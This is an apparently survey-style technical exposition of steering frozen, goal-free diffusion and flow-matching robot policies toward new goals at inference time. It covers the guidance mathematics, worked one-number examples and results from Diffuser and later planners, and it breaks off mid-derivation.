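# Steering goal-free diffusion policies toward unseen goals at inference time

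## What a goal-free diffusion policy learns, and what counts as an unseen goal

A diffusion policy is a program that controls a robot. It starts with random numbers and turns them into a short sequence of movements through a series of small corrections. A neural network learns those corrections from recordings of people or scripted planners operating the robot. In many such policies, the network is not given the goal of each recording. It receives the scene and the movement, and learns which movements are plausible in which scenes.

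Inference-time steering methods make a trained goal-free diffusion policy pursue a particular goal without retraining it. At each denoising step, a second function scores how well the partly denoised movement meets the goal, and the gradient of that score shifts the step toward a better result. This adjustment is called guidance, the scoring function is the guide, and the original network, whose weights stay frozen, is the base policy. How much guidance can achieve depends on what the base policy learned and how far the new goal is from that.

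### Demonstrations with several purposes

Policies of this kind come from imitation learning, mostly from its most basic form, behaviour cloning, which is supervised learning on pairs of an observation and the action a demonstrator took next. In the simplest version, regression, the network outputs one action, and training minimises the squared distance between it and the recorded action.

That works as long as each scene has only one correct continuation. For *Inference-Time Policy Steering through Human Interactions*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) moved a robot arm by hand through 60 demonstrations of putting a bowl in a toy kitchen's microwave and 60 of putting a bowl in its sink. They then merged the two sets, so one scene can have two correct continuations. A simpler example is a table with two bowls, where half the demonstrators reach for the left one and half for the right. The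 action that minimises squared error is the average of the two, so a regression policy sends the hand between the bowls, where no demonstrator went.

A distribution with several separate peaks, or modes, is multimodal. In *Diffusion Policy*, Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023) distinguish two ways in which robot data become multimodal. In the short run, there may be several ways to do the same thing, such as going round an obstacle on either side. Over a longer stretch, demonstrators may complete the same sub-tasks in different orders. In one simulated kitchen often used as a test, each demonstration completes four tasks in an arbitrary order. Such data call for a model of the whole distribution of actions given the observation, so that the robot can draw one sample and stick to it.

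### From noise to an action chunk

Chi and colleagues took their tool for this from image generation. Their policy produces an action chunk $A$, a short sequence of future actions, given recent observations $O$. Training begins with a recorded chunk $A^0$. The procedure picks a noise level $k$ at random, draws Gaussian noise $\epsilon$, and blends the two:

$$A^k = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_k}\,A^0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}\,\epsilon$$

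The number $\bar\alpha_k$ falls from nearly 1 (almost clean) to nearly 0 (almost pure noise) as $k$ rises. The network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives the blend, the noise level and the observation, and has to predict the noise that went in:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(O, A^k, k)\big\|^2$$

This is regression again, but on the noise. Under squared error the best possible answer is the average of all the noise samples that could have produced this particular blend, and for Gaussian noise that average has a useful property. It is proportional to the score, the gradient of the log-density of noisy chunks. In the notation above, the relation that Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, give for diffusion models in general reads

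$$\epsilon_\theta(O, A^k, k) \approx -\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}\;\nabla_{A^k} \log p_k(A^k \mid O)$$

The predicted noise therefore points away from plausible behaviour, so subtracting it makes the chunk more plausible. All steering relies on treating the predicted noise as a gradient, because another gradient can then be added to it. This is an approximation, since, as Ho and Salimans point out, an unconstrained network's output need not be the exact gradient of any function.

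The action distribution can be written as $p(A \mid O) = e^{-E(A,O)}/Z(O)$, where the energy $E$ is low for likely actions and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Computing $Z$ is intractable, and earlier energy-based policies were unstable to train because they had to estimate it. A diffusion policy instead learns the gradient of $\log p(A \mid O)$ with respect to $A$, which does not involve $Z$ because $Z$ does not depend on the action. Chi and colleagues credit the stability of their training to this.

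To generate a chunk, the policy draws $A^K$ from a Gaussian and repeats one update until $k$ reaches zero:

$$A^{k-1} = c_k\big(A^k - \gamma_k\,\epsilon_\theta(O, A^k, k) + \eta_k\big), \qquad \eta_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma_k^2 I)$$

Here $c_k$, $\gamma_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are fixed schedules: a rescaling, a step size and the amount of fresh noise. At any point along the way, one can also solve the blending equation for the finished chunk that the network currently predicts, the clean estimate:

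$$\hat A^0 = \frac{A^k - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}\;\epsilon_\theta(O, A^k, k)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_k}}$$

A one-number example shows why this procedure avoids the averaging that makes plain regression fail. Let "left bowl" be $-1$ and "right bowl" be $+1$, equally common in the data. For a perfect network, the clean estimate at a noisy value $y$ is $\tanh\!\big(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_k}\,y/(1-\bar\alpha_k)\big)$. Early on, with $\bar\alpha_k = 0.1$, a noisy value of 0.5 gives an estimate of about 0.17, only slightly toward the right bowl. Later, with $\bar\alpha_k = 0.9$, the same value gives almost exactly 1. The network averages the two bowls at first, but the random starting point and the noise added along the way determine which bowl the later steps settle on.

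After generating a chunk, the robot executes only the first part, looks again, and generates a new one. Chi and colleagues found that executing eight steps before replanning was best for most of their tasks. The robot reacts too slowly if it executes many more steps than that, and if it executes many fewer, consecutive draws can come from different modes, making the hand dither between left and right. For their real robots, they trained with 100 noise levels but used only 10 denoising steps in operation, which took 0.1 seconds on a 2020-era graphics card.

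Many newer policies use flow matching, a close relative of diffusion with a simpler formulation. *Flowing With Purpose* (Machado, Chapin and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard form. A straight line connects a noise sample to a recorded chunk, $A^\tau = \tau A + (1-\tau)\epsilon$, with $\tau$ running from 0 (noise) to 1 (data). The velocity along that line is $A - \epsilon$, and a network $v_\theta(A^\tau, O)$ learns to predict it by minimizing squared error. Generation starts from noise and takes small steps along the predicted velocity, $A^{\tau+\delta} = A^\tau + \delta\, v_\theta(A^\tau, O)$. As in diffusion, many lines cross near the noise end, where the network can only learn their mean direction, and the lines separate as they approach the data.

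### Whether the modes survive training

In principle, then, a diffusion policy trained on mixed demonstrations can produce every behaviour in them, and a guide can select one. For example, in Push-T, where a round tip pushes a T-shaped block onto a target, Chi and colleagues' policy approached the block from the left and from the right about equally often and committed to one side in each run.

More recent results make this look optimistic. In *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) started the T rotated 180 degrees from its target, so that turning it clockwise or counterclockwise is equally good, and made every training batch exactly symmetric by pairing each demonstration with its mirror image. Across the ten policies they trained, an average of 97.6% of a policy's runs went in its more common direction, and eight of the ten never produced the other direction in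 50 attempts. The more common direction differed from policy to policy, which rules out a hidden advantage of one side. In two simulated tasks with four equally demonstrated modes, one mode never appeared.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether this collapse comes from diffusion itself or from the trained network. They computed the ideal denoiser directly from the demonstrations and ran it with the same sampler. It produced both directions in roughly equal shares, which suggests that the trained network is responsible. They then moved the noisy input from one mode towards the other and measured how much the predicted clean action changed. It changed by 4.29 for the ideal denoiser and 0.24 for the trained ones. In the bowl example, this corresponds to a tanh curve that is nearly flat at the noise level where left and right should separate. Changing how training pairs noise with action chunks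 raised the neglected direction from 2.4% to 35% of runs, so the collapse can be at least partly fixed, though few policies in use have been trained this way.

Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, reached a compatible conclusion by a different route. They sampled many action chunks from flow-matching policies in states chosen to be as ambiguous as possible, and found a single cluster every time. They also had the robot execute the average of 64 samples, which should fail badly if the samples fall into separate modes. Success fell from 0.97 to 0.95 on Push-T, from 0.99 to 0.97 in the simulated kitchen, and from 0.80 to 0.76 on a task of hanging up a tool. They suggest that because observations have many dimensions and demonstrations are few, the data rarely contain two conflicting actions for nearly the same scene. The policy learns one action per scene, and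 that action can change quickly from one scene to another. On this account, behavior varies mainly between situations, and in the simulated kitchen even deterministic policies completed the tasks in about as many different orders as the flow-matching policies did.

This does not hold for every policy. Wang and colleagues trained a policy on five million steps of block stacking in which a planner chose blocks at random. From a single state, the policy proposed reaching for several different blocks. *DynaGuide* (Du and Song, 2025) steers a base policy on a simulated desk that spreads its behaviour fairly evenly over drawers, switches, buttons and cabinets. Zhang and colleagues had 206 demonstrations per simulated task, so the quantity of data may explain some of the difference. It probably does not explain all of it, because their mirrored batches did contain the conflicting actions that Pan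 and colleagues find missing elsewhere. Anyone planning to steer a policy should sample from it first, because the dataset is a poor guide to which behaviours the network will readily produce.

### What "goal-free" and "unconditional" mean

The literature uses "unconditional" for at least two arrangements. *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (Janner, Du and colleagues, 2022) trains a diffusion model on whole trajectories, future states and actions together, with no reward as input. The network is fully unconditional because its only inputs are a noisy trajectory and the noise level. The sampler supplies the robot's current state by writing it over the first state of the plan after each denoising step.

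A diffusion policy in the style of Chi and colleagues models $p(A \mid O)$ instead, taking the observation as input and generating only actions. Wang and colleagues use "unconditional sampling" from such a policy to mean sampling without the user's input; the policy still receives the observation. A guide can steer a trajectory model by directly scoring the future states it generates. Because a diffusion policy of this kind generates no future states, a guide that scores outcomes needs a separate source of predictions.

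"Goal-free" here covers both arrangements. A goal-free policy may receive the current observation but takes no goal, reward or instruction as input. The demonstrations need not be aimless. Every person in the toy kitchen was heading for the microwave or the sink, but the training set left that information out. A goal-free policy may also have a narrow repertoire. The real-robot policy that Du and Song steer learned only to pick up a cup and set it on a saucer, which leaves only the choice of cup open.

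Many current diffusion and flow-matching policies are not goal-free by this definition because they are part of vision-language-action models (VLAs), large robot policies that take images and a written instruction. *Beyond Noise Steering* (2026) names RDT and π0 as examples. The difference is not always visible in the notation. Machado and colleagues write their policy as $p(A \mid o)$, just like a goal-free one, but their $o$ includes a description of the task in words. A VLA's instruction narrows the action distribution before any guide acts, so steering a VLA towards something its instructions never covered is a related but separate problem. Results of that kind are labelled "language-conditioned" below.

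### Supplying the goal during training instead

The main alternative to guidance is goal conditioning, which makes the goal an input from the start by training $\pi(a \mid s, g)$, the distribution of actions given a state and a goal. The goal labels can be obtained without manual annotation. *Goal-Conditioned Imitation Learning using Score-based Diffusion Policies* (Reuss, Li and colleagues, 2023) used play data, which are recordings of people operating a robot with no assigned task. It labelled each stretch of behaviour with a goal by taking a state that occurred later in the same recording.

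Classifier-free guidance goes a step further. During training, the procedure replaces the goal with a blank token some fraction of the time, so one network learns to predict noise both with a goal and without. At sampling time the two predictions combine:

$$\tilde\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(A^k, g) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(A^k, \varnothing)$$

Both terms also take the observation and noise level as inputs. With $w = 0$ this is ordinary goal conditioning, and a larger $w$ amplifies the goal's effect on the prediction. By Bayes' rule, $\log p(g \mid A) = \log p(A \mid g) - \log p(A)$ up to a constant, so the difference between the two predictions acts like the gradient of a classifier that predicts whether a chunk belongs to goal $g$. Reuss and colleagues trained a single network this way and got both a goal-dependent and a goal-independent policy.

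The same formula also shows a limitation. The hidden classifier is the network's own response to $g$, which is extrapolation when that kind of goal never appeared in training. New goals of a familiar type may be fine. If training used every later state as a goal, a photograph of some other reachable state is probably close enough. Problems arise with goals in a form nobody planned for, such as "anything but the left drawer", or a photograph of an open drawer with the arm and everything else in the wrong place. Du and Song therefore argue for guidance by a separate model. The base policy never receives the goal, so a strange goal cannot push the policy's inputs out of distribution (outside the range of its training data).

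### Three grades of unseen goal

A goal-free policy never received a goal, so every goal is unseen to it in that sense. Claiming that a method steers the policy to unseen goals is therefore uninformative without some description of how familiar the required behaviour was. Three grades of familiarity are enough to classify most of the evidence.

Grade one is behaviour that is common in the training data but never labelled as a goal, such as pressing a particular button on the simulated desk or taking the bowl to the sink. The guide only has to select among behaviours the policy already produces.

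Grade two covers behaviour that is rare in the training data or combines familiar parts in a new way. As an example of rare behaviour, Du and Song cut the demonstrations of switching on a light to as little as 1% of their original number, trained the base policy, and then steered it towards the switch. For new combinations, Janner and colleagues trained a model only on straight paths and had it join pieces of them into V-shaped ones.

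Grade three is behaviour absent from the base policy's training data. Du and Song's example is getting the cup-and-saucer policy to touch a computer mouse. The grade depends only on the data used to train the base policy, which generates the movements. Their guide was trained on recordings that included computer mice, so the system as a whole had information about them.

The boundaries between these grades are not sharp. The direction that Zhang and colleagues' policy neglected made up about half of the demonstrations but only 2.4% of the policy's runs, so it is grade one judged by the data and grade two judged by the policy. Whether a goal counts as grade three depends on whether one looks at the whole task or at short segments of motion. No demonstration shows the arm touching a mouse, but many show it reaching towards a spot on a table, and a robot that replans every few steps can combine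 familiar segments into a motion it was never shown.

Papers disagree about whether anything beyond that is possible. *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (He, 2025) proposes that diffusion policies trained on few demonstrations work as lookup tables, finding the training image most like the current one and replaying the actions stored with it. Given pictures of cats and dogs, the policy still returned an action sequence from its training data. If so, guidance on a policy trained on little data can only draw on a fixed set of action chunks. *Inference-Time Robot Behavior Steering through Physically-Aware Reconfiguration of Task-Structure* (2026) argues that existing methods all steer within the policy's action distribution and that genuine steering has to reach outside it. *Towards Deploying VLA without Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes a similar assumption as usual for language-conditioned policies,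 that the policy can already generate a viable action but is weak at selecting one. Wang and colleagues are more hopeful, writing that guidance inside the denoising loop can potentially uncover more modes in states where the unguided policy offers only one, though they warn that the resulting samples may fall outside the training distribution.

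## How a new objective is combined with the frozen model

Guidance does not search freely for behaviour that meets a goal. It samples, at least approximately, from a particular probability distribution, which comes from multiplying two functions. The first is the base policy's own density $p(x)$, where $x$ is whatever the model generates, either an action chunk or a whole trajectory. The second, $h(x)$, is large where $x$ meets the new objective and small where it does not:

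$$\tilde p(x) = \frac{p(x)\,h(x)}{Z}, \qquad h(x) = e^{-E_h(x)}$$

Here $E_h$ is the energy of the objective, for instance the squared distance between the gripper's final position and a target, and the constant $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Janner and colleagues write the same product as $p(\tau)h(\tau)$, where $\tau$ is the trajectory rather than flow time. If the policy takes an observation $O$, $p(x)$ is short for $p(x \mid O)$, and $O$ stays fixed while the policy generates a chunk.

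A behaviour is likely under the product only if both factors are reasonably large, so it must be plausible under the base policy $p$ and good for the objective $h$. Because the factors are separate, training fits $p$ once and anyone can write a new $h$ afterwards.

### From a product to a sum of gradients

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\log \tilde p(x) = \log p(x) + \log h(x) - \log Z$$

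$Z$ drops out on differentiation, as it did for the base policy:

$$\nabla \log \tilde p(x) = \nabla \log p(x) + \nabla \log h(x) = \nabla \log p(x) - \nabla E_h(x)$$

The first term is the score, which the diffusion model has already learned to estimate. The second is the gradient of the guide, computed by automatic differentiation. When there are several objectives, their $h$ functions are multiplied and the gradients of their guides are added.

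Denoising works on noisy versions of $x$, so it needs a similar relation at every noise level $k$. Adding noise to samples from $\tilde p$ produces the density $p_k(x^k)\,h_k(x^k)/Z$, in which $h$ is replaced by $h_k(x^k)$, the average of $h$ over all the clean behaviours that $x^k$ could have come from. Computing that average takes a lot of work, so guides used in practice approximate it, with errors that shrink as the noise decreases.

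When the objective is a yes-or-no property $y$, such as "the bowl ends up in the sink", a classifier $p(y \mid x)$ can serve as $h$. Bayes' rule then gives the product a familiar meaning:

$$p(x \mid y) = \frac{p(x)\,p(y \mid x)}{p(y)}, \qquad \nabla \log p(x \mid y) = \nabla \log p(x) + \nabla \log p(y \mid x)$$

Sampling from this distribution is equivalent to running the base policy repeatedly and keeping only the runs that have property $y$, but without generating the runs that would be discarded. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, made the classifier version work on a large scale. They trained a classifier to recognise the category of noisy images and used its gradient to steer an image model trained without category labels. The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) calls the classifier's term an "adversarial gradient", which is a useful reminder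 that raising a classifier's confidence does not always improve the image.

### The update at each denoising step

A diffusion policy predicts noise, and the predicted noise is approximately $-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}$ times the score. Adding the guide's gradient to the score therefore means subtracting a multiple of it from the predicted noise:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x^k, k) - s\,\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}\;\nabla \log h_k(x^k)$$

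The sampler then uses $\hat\epsilon$ in place of $\epsilon_\theta$. It removes this noise from $x^k$, so the minus sign moves the sample towards higher $h$. The multiplier $s$ is the guidance scale, and $s=1$ corresponds to the derivation above.

Samplers that draw each step at random have a second form available. The unguided step draws $x^{k-1}$ from a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. Dhariwal and Nichol replace $\log h$ near $\mu$ with a straight line and complete the square. The result is the same Gaussian with its mean moved:

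$$x^{k-1} \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu + s\,\Sigma\,\nabla \log h(\mu),\; \Sigma\big)$$

The straight line approximates $\log h$ well if $\log h$ curves little over the width of one step, so *Diffusion Models* (2025) states the result as a first-order approximation for small steps. Because of the factor $\Sigma$, a given gradient moves the plan furthest at the steps where the sampler adds the most randomness, and hardly at all near the end of sampling.

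Flow-matching policies need the same sum in terms of velocity. With noise at $\tau=0$ and data at $\tau=1$, *Flow-Direct* (2026) gives the relation between velocity and score on the straight-line path, from which the guided velocity follows:

$$v = \frac{x}{\tau} + \frac{1-\tau}{\tau}\nabla \log p_\tau(x), \qquad \hat v = v + s\,\frac{1-\tau}{\tau}\,\nabla \log h_\tau(x)$$

*Flow Matching Guide and Code* (2024) derives the guided form for a wider family of noise schedules. The plus sign on the gradient depends on the direction of time. *Flow Matching in Latent Space* (2023) uses the opposite convention, in which the velocity points from data towards noise and the sampler follows it backwards, so the gradient is subtracted. Using one convention's formula in code written for the other will steer the robot away from its goal.

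The factor $(1-\tau)/\tau$ is 9 at $\tau=0.1$ and 0.11 at $\tau=0.9$, and it grows without limit towards pure noise. In the exact formula, $h_\tau$ is nearly flat close to pure noise, which compensates for the large factor. With an approximate guide this compensation can fail, and Feng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Guidance of Flow Matching*, include a version whose strength follows a hand-set schedule. They also show that flow guidance and diffusion guidance coincide only if the noise is Gaussian and training pairs noise with data at random. Most flow-matching policies satisfy both conditions. Zhang and colleagues' remedy for collapsed modes changes the pairing, so the formula probably holds only approximately for a policy repaired that way. Feng and colleagues expect non-random pairing to do little harm if it is done within small batches.

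### What the guidance scale does

Multiplying the gradient by $s$ is the same as raising $h$ to the power $s$, since $s\nabla \log h = \nabla \log h^s$. A larger scale therefore makes the objective sharper without changing the base policy.

Dhariwal and Nichol needed a guidance scale well above 1. At a scale of 1, their classifier gave the finished images about a 50% chance of belonging to the intended category, but the images did not look like that category. Larger scales raised the probability close to 100% and produced images that did. On a standard measure of distance from real photographs, where lower is better, the model trained without labels scored 26.2 unguided, 33.0 at scale 1 and 12.0 at scale 10. A model trained with labels scored 10.9 without guidance. Guidance at scale 10 therefore came close to training with labels, but it reduced the variety of the images. Recall, which measures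 how much of the range of real images the model covers, fell from 0.65 at scale 1 to 0.44 at scale 10.

Losing variety is less of a problem for a robot than for an image generator, because the robot needs only one good action. A bigger concern is where a sharpened objective moves the samples, which can be calculated exactly in an example where each sample is a single number.

### Selecting a learned behaviour, then leaving it

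Suppose that a base policy's density over a single number $x$ is

$$p(x) = 0.9\,\mathcal{N}(-1,\,0.2^2) + 0.1\,\mathcal{N}(+1,\,0.2^2)$$

The left bowl is at $-1$ and the right bowl is at $+1$, and this policy reaches for the left bowl nine times in ten. Let the guide be a Gaussian bump around a goal $g$ with width $w$, so that $h(x) = \exp\!\big(-(x-g)^2/2w^2\big)$. Multiplying the guidance scale by 4 has the same effect as halving $w$.

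The product of two Gaussians is again a Gaussian, so both modes survive in altered form. For a mode centred on $m$, the new centre and the factor by which its weight changes are

$$m' = \frac{m\,w^2 + 0.04\,g}{w^2 + 0.04}, \qquad \exp\!\left(-\frac{(m-g)^2}{2(w^2+0.04)}\right)$$

followed by a rescaling so that the weights sum to one.

| Goal $g$ | Width $w$ | Guidance scale, counting $w=1$ as 1 | Samples from the right-hand mode | Centre of those samples | Original mode's density there, relative to its peak |
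|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 0 | 10% | 1.00 | 1 |
| +1 | 1 | 1 | 43% | 1.00 | 1 |
| +1 | 0.5 | 4 | 99% | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 4 | 10% | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 100 | 10% | 0.20 | 0.0003 |

With the goal at $+1$, the right-hand mode is already at the goal and keeps its full weight, while the left-hand mode keeps 15% of its weight at $w=1$ and 0.1% at $w=0.5$. This raises the right-hand mode, the rare behaviour, from 10% of samples to 43% at $w=1$ and 99% at $w=0.5$, and the samples still look like the demonstrations. Even if the right-hand mode had started at 1%, guidance with $w=0.5$ would have raised it to 91%. A mode with a probability of exactly zero would have stayed at zero, which is why it matters whether training preserves the modes in the data.

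If the goal is instead at 0, halfway between the bowls, both modes are equally far from it, so guidance shifts the modes but leaves the split at 90 to 10. At $w=0.5$ the right-hand samples centre on 0.86, well within the normal spread of the demonstrations. At $w=0.1$ they centre on 0.20, where the gradient towards the bowl, $(1-x)/0.04$, cancels the gradient towards the goal, $x/0.01$. The right-hand mode's density there is $e^{-8}$ of its peak, about one part in 3,000. The hand now reaches between the bowls, where no demonstrator went, but still stops short of the goal.

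The same width of 0.5 gives almost complete selection in one case and a mild shift in the other. If a learned behaviour already meets the goal, moderate guidance selects it and changes little else. If none does, only strong guidance brings the robot near the goal, and it moves the samples into a region with hardly any training data. The example optimistically assumes that the learned score remains correct there.

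### Diffuser, the first version for robots

Janner and colleagues brought guidance to robot behaviour in 2022 with a planner called Diffuser. As far as they knew, nobody had used diffusion models for decision-making before. Their model generates a whole plan as an array with one column per time step, holding a state and the action taken in it:

$$x = (c_0, c_1, \dots, c_T), \qquad \text{with column } c_t = (s_t, a_t)$$

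The network slides small filters along the time axis, much as an image network slides them across pixels. It accepts an array of any length, so the width of the initial noise determines how far ahead the plan reaches. To control a robot, the algorithm repeats five steps:

1. Read the robot's current state and fill an empty array with Gaussian noise.
2. Run the network on the noisy plan to get the mean $\mu$ of a slightly cleaner one.
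3. Compute the gradient of the guide $\mathcal{J}$ at $\mu$, and draw the cleaner plan from $\mathcal{N}(\mu + s\,\Sigma\,\nabla\mathcal{J}(\mu),\,\Sigma)$.
4. Write the robot's real current state over the first state in the plan. Return to step 2 until no noise is left.
5. Execute the first action, discard the rest of the plan, and start again from step 1.

The third step is the shifted mean derived above, with $\mathcal{J} = \log h$. In the reinforcement-learning experiments, $\mathcal{J}$ is a second network that predicts the total reward of a trajectory. This choice follows from treating the exponential of a step's reward as the probability that the step is optimal, so that $\log h$ is the sum of the rewards and the energy is its negative. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same approach for flow matching, with the negative of a learned value function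 as the energy.

Diffuser averaged 77.5 on nine standard datasets of simulated running robots, where 100 is an expert's score. Plain behaviour cloning averaged 51.9, and the best competing method averaged 78.9. Janner and colleagues also used their trained model as a simulator inside a conventional planning algorithm, but that combination did no better than random. They concluded that the benefit came from planning within the denoising process, not from more accurate predictions.

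A guidance scale that selects a behaviour cleanly in one task can be far too strong in another. A value of 0.1 worked for every task except one, which needed 0.0001. Shortening the plan from 32 steps to 4 also required a lower scale, which was 0.001 for a running robot called HalfCheetah.

### Reaching a goal by inpainting

Some objectives are all or nothing, such as requiring a plan to end at a given spot. In the one-number example, this is the limit in which $w$ goes to zero. The bump $h$ becomes an infinitely narrow spike, called a Dirac delta, and the centre of the samples moves all the way to $g$. A spike has no usable gradient, so Diffuser enforces the requirement directly. After each unguided denoising step, the sampler writes the required state into its column of the array, as it does with the robot's current state. The next denoising step then adjusts the neighbouring columns to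 fit. This technique is called inpainting, after the image-editing method in which a model fills in the missing part of a picture around pixels that must stay as they are.

The maze experiments used this method in Maze2D, where a point has to travel to a goal that may be hundreds of steps away and gets no reward until it arrives. The training data came from a controller moving between randomly chosen locations. Diffuser fixed the first and last states, filled in the path between them, and followed that path without replanning. With one permanent goal, it averaged 119.5 over three maze sizes, on a scale where a reference expert scores 100. IQL, a strong reinforcement-learning method, averaged 47.0.

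Janner and colleagues then moved the goal to a random place at the start of every episode. They kept the trained Diffuser and changed only the final state that the sampler wrote in, and it scored 129.4 on average. They trained a new version of IQL that took the goal as an input, and it averaged 16.9. A conventional planner with access to the maze's true physics scored 21.5, so knowing the dynamics is not enough to solve this problem.

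These numbers are impressive for changing goals without retraining, but the training data already contained similar behaviour. The controller that produced the data had travelled all over the maze, so most of these goals are grade one. The maze results are evidence only about inpainting, because the steering used no gradient.

### Stacking blocks in a chosen order

The block-stacking experiments do test gradients. Janner and colleagues trained one model on 10,000 demonstrations of a scripted planner stacking blocks with a simulated arm, then tested it on three tasks: build any tower, build a tower in a specified order, and move the blocks into a specified new arrangement. The first task needed no guidance. For the other two, they multiplied two $h$ functions. One was a classifier, trained on the same demonstrations, that detects whether block A is on block B. The other penalised plans in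 which the arm was not touching the right block during the first 64 steps.

On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is perfect execution, Diffuser scored 58.7 on free stacking, 45.6 on ordered stacking and 58.9 on rearrangement. Requiring a particular order lowered the stacking score by about 13 points. Partway through an ordered stack, the arm can face block positions that never occurred in the demonstrations, so part of ordered stacking is grade two.

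The comparison with other methods is less informative because the two reinforcement-learning algorithms, retrained with the goal as an input, scored zero on both guided tasks. Beating them doesn't show how guidance compares with a good goal-conditioned policy. A diffusion model trained with goals would have been a much stronger baseline.

### From straight lines to V shapes

In Diffuser's most suggestive result, a model trained on straight paths produced V-shaped ones. Janner and colleagues fixed a start and a goal that no single training path connected, and the model joined two straight paths where they crossed. They attributed this to the network's small filters. At each denoising step, every part of the plan depends only on nearby time steps, so the network makes each stretch look like training data without constraining the overall shape. They presented the result as an illustration and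 reported no success rate.

Later measurements suggest that the explanation is right but that Diffuser's own network fits it poorly. Clark and Shkurti (2025), in *What Do You Need for Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Planning?*, built tasks whose solutions require combining parts of different training trajectories. The two most common designs, one of them the U-Net that Diffuser uses, mostly reproduced combinations found within a single training trajectory. The U-Net repeatedly shrinks and re-expands the plan, so each part of its output can depend on the entire plan. Clark and Shkurti removed the shrinking, kept the filters small, and made the network treat a skill the same way wherever it occurs in the plan.

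They then used inpainting to fix new start and goal pairs in a maze. The U-Net succeeded in none of its attempts, and the redesigned network, Eq-Net, succeeded in over 83%. A network with small filters but added information about each state's position in the plan succeeded in 13%. In another test, a real arm had to pick up a cube in one area and place it in another, a combination absent from its three training trajectories. Eq-Net succeeded 77% of the time, and the two common designs never did. *Improving Trajectory Stitching with Flow Models* (2025) reports a better result for the U-Net, which joined paths when the endpoints were inpainted, but it also attributes the success to locality.

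These results may differ because of the amount of training data. Clark and Shkurti found that every design learned to combine paths given enough training trajectories, and that the networks depended less on distant time steps as the data grew. Straight lines in an open square are also a much easier case than paths through a maze.

Policies that generate short chunks can combine behaviours in another way. When Clark and Shkurti trained Chi and colleagues' diffusion policy on their manipulation tasks, it combined skills about as well as Eq-Net did. The policy processes only a short stretch of time at once and replans often, so it cannot be tied to one complete training trajectory. A goal-free diffusion policy may therefore be better at grade-two goals than the original whole-trajectory planner, as long as its guide can identify which short movement leads towards the goal.

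### What followed Diffuser

Much of the later work abandoned the frozen, goal-free model. Among the successors listed in *Prior-Guided Diffusion Planning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Decision Diffuser takes the desired reward as an input during training, and AdaptDiffuser is fine-tuned on trajectories generated with guidance. Other work kept the model goal-free but changed how it builds long plans. *Generative Trajectory Stitching through Diffusion Composition* (2025) generates several overlapping pieces that influence one another, and *Energy-based Compositional Diffusion Planning* treats the full trajectory as the minimum of a sum of local energies.

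Diffusion planners have improved since Diffuser. In *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?*, Lu, Han and colleagues (2025) trained and tested more than 6,000 diffusion models to find out which design choices matter. Their best combination averaged 163.6 on the single-goal mazes, against Diffuser's 119.5, and 83.2 against 13.3 on AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot walks through the maze. Several design changes contributed, including a different network and plans that skip time steps. They also found that generating several unguided plans and keeping the one with the best predicted reward usually beat gradient guidance. They suspect that this happens when the data already contain plenty of near-optimal behaviour. Their explanation fits the one-number example, where twenty unguided draws have an 88% chance of including the 10% mode but would have only an 18% chance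 of including a 1% mode.

The gradient can still help. Feng and colleagues ran a flow-matching planner on the nine running-robot datasets with and without gradient guidance. Its average score was 54.3 without guidance, barely better than behaviour cloning, and 75.8 with it. However, the guide rewarded high return, and the datasets contain at least some high-return behaviour.

Goals that are unlikely under the training data are harder to reach. In *Tree-Guided Diffusion Planner*, Jeon, Min and Park (2025) required a maze planner to pass through a piece of gold off the shortest path before reaching its final goal. Diffuser with ordinary gradient guidance scored an average of 6.8 when the final goal was fixed and 8.8 when it varied. Choosing the best of many plans from the same model raised these averages to 21.1 and 44.9. Jeon and colleagues' method, which spreads its plans apart and then refines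 segments of them, reached 43.7 and 72.4. The base model could evidently produce suitable paths, or at least parts of them, that a single guided run missed.

The choice of $h$ causes part of the trouble. The task requires one point on the path to touch the gold, but the guide summed the distances from every point to the gold. Its gradient therefore pulls the whole plan towards the gold, including the parts that should head elsewhere. Jeon and colleagues also found that the best guidance scale varied between gold positions within the same maze, depending on how far the gold lay from the model's unguided path.

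## Why guidance at noisy steps is only approximate

An objective such as "finish at the right-hand bowl" scores finished actions, but guidance needs a gradient while the action is still partly noise and could become any of many finished actions. The exact gradient comes from $h_k$, the average of $h$ over those outcomes, and each practical substitute for that average introduces its own error.

### The exact quantity

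Write $q(x^k \mid x^0)$ for the density of the noisy action $x^k$ that results from adding noise to a finished action $x^0$. Adding noise to samples from the target distribution $\tilde p$ then gives

$$\tilde p_k(x^k) = \frac{1}{Z}\int q(x^k \mid x^0)\,p(x^0)\,e^{-E_h(x^0)}\,dx^0$$

By Bayes' rule, $q(x^k \mid x^0)\,p(x^0) = p_k(x^k)\,p(x^0 \mid x^k)$. The factor $p_k(x^k)$ does not depend on $x^0$, so it moves outside the integral, and what remains inside is an average over finished actions:

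$$\tilde p_k(x^k) = \frac{p_k(x^k)}{Z}\;\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-E_h(x^0)} \,\big|\, x^k\big]$$

The average is $h_k$, so the exact objective at noise level $k$ is

$$E_k(x^k) = -\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-E_h(x^0)} \,\big|\, x^k\big]$$

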